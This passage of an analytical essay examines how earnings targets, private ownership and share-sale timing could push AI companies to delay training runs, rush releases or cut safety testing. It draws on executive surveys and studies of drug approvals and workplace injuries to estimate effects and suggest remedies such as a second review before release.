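Anthropic's founders have less to fear from missing forecasts because public shareholders cannot outvote them. Executives told Graham and colleagues that repeated misses could end a career, and one said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." But in the same survey, owning a large stake did not make managers noticeably more patient. Where insiders owned more of the company, 58% of executives said it might delay a project to meet a target, compared with 52% elsewhere, a difference that could easily be chance. Owning shares is not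 the same as controlling the votes, so this is only partial evidence about founders.

Private ownership seems to change the source of the pressure more than the amount. Of the 46 executives at private companies in the survey, 39% said that meeting targets helped to support their share price, compared with 82% at public companies. But 70% wanted to avoid breaking the terms of their loans, compared with 27% at public companies. The two groups were about equally likely to say they might delay a project. OpenAI, which is also private, has to satisfy the investors and suppliers that finance it. Its losses may matter more than its ownership, since 71% of executives at unprofitable companies said they might delay a project, compared with 51% at profitable ones.

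At an AI company, however, the delayed project might be a training run. Training a large model costs money long before the model earns any, so a company can report a smaller loss this quarter by postponing the next run. It can also release a finished model sooner to bring in revenue, or cut safety research that customers will never see. An earnings target could therefore slow the development of new models while speeding up the release of existing ones. Technology companies in the survey were more willing than others to make such cuts, with 90% saying they might reduce discretionary spending.

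The method that makes the vesting study persuasive would be hard to apply to a private AI company. Vesting matters in that study because it lets executives sell their shares, but sales at a private company usually depend on a tender offer, which management arranges only months ahead and may time to follow expected good news. An IPO offers a somewhat better test, because insiders usually have to wait a fixed period, often about six months, before they can sell freely. Researchers could check whether launches cluster just before this period ends. But six months is short enough that a company could plan its launches around the end date, or agree to a date that suits launches it has already planned.

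AI developers also release too few models for this kind of statistics. Suppose a company launches one model a month and expected share sales raise the number of launches by 20%. In N months with expected sales, there would be 0.2N extra launches, while chance alone would typically move the total by about √N. For the extra launches to be twice as large as that random variation,

0.2N = 2√N, so N = 100.

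In the vesting study, chief executives had about 2.4 vesting months a year. At that rate, one company would take over 40 years to accumulate 100 vesting months. Ten similar companies could together reach 100 in about four years, but only if researchers knew when each company's executives expected to sell. Researchers could detect a large effect sooner.

Drug regulators bunched their approvals at the end of the month with no bets, bonuses or share sales involved, and engineers may do the same with launches. A cluster of AI launches in the last days of a month would therefore be weak evidence that bets had influenced them.

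OpenAI's nine days of testing for GPT-4o resemble a hurried December drug review more than a chief executive's share sale, since no known payment depended on the date. However, the FDA is separate from the companies that profit from its approvals. The people who review a model at an AI company usually work for the company that wants to sell it and own some of its shares, so they have both a deadline and a financial interest in the release.

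Cohen and colleagues suggest two remedies for hurried approvals that an AI company could adapt. A regulator could limit approvals in any month to twice the average of the previous 11 months. It could also hold back drugs approved just before a holiday until someone has reviewed them again in January. Most AI companies launch too few models for a monthly limit to matter, but a second review is practical. A developer that tested a model under a fixed deadline could first release it to a small group, and have different staff repeat the most important tests before opening it to everyone.

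The injury study may understate the problem for AI. An injured worker costs the employer money, and workers can demand higher pay, join a union or leave. Most people whom an AI accident would harm can't put that kind of pressure on the developer. If the company's own costs weakened the link between earnings targets and injuries, the link should be stronger where outsiders bear nearly all the loss.

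The study doesn't show how much stronger, because it measured workplace injuries, which are far more common than catastrophic AI accidents. A 12% increase in injuries meant about one extra injury for every 200 workers. The same proportional increase would raise the first section's invented 1% chance of an accident to 1.12%. Nobody could detect that change from a company's record, but if an accident would do $500 billion of harm to outsiders, the change would add $600 million to their expected losses.
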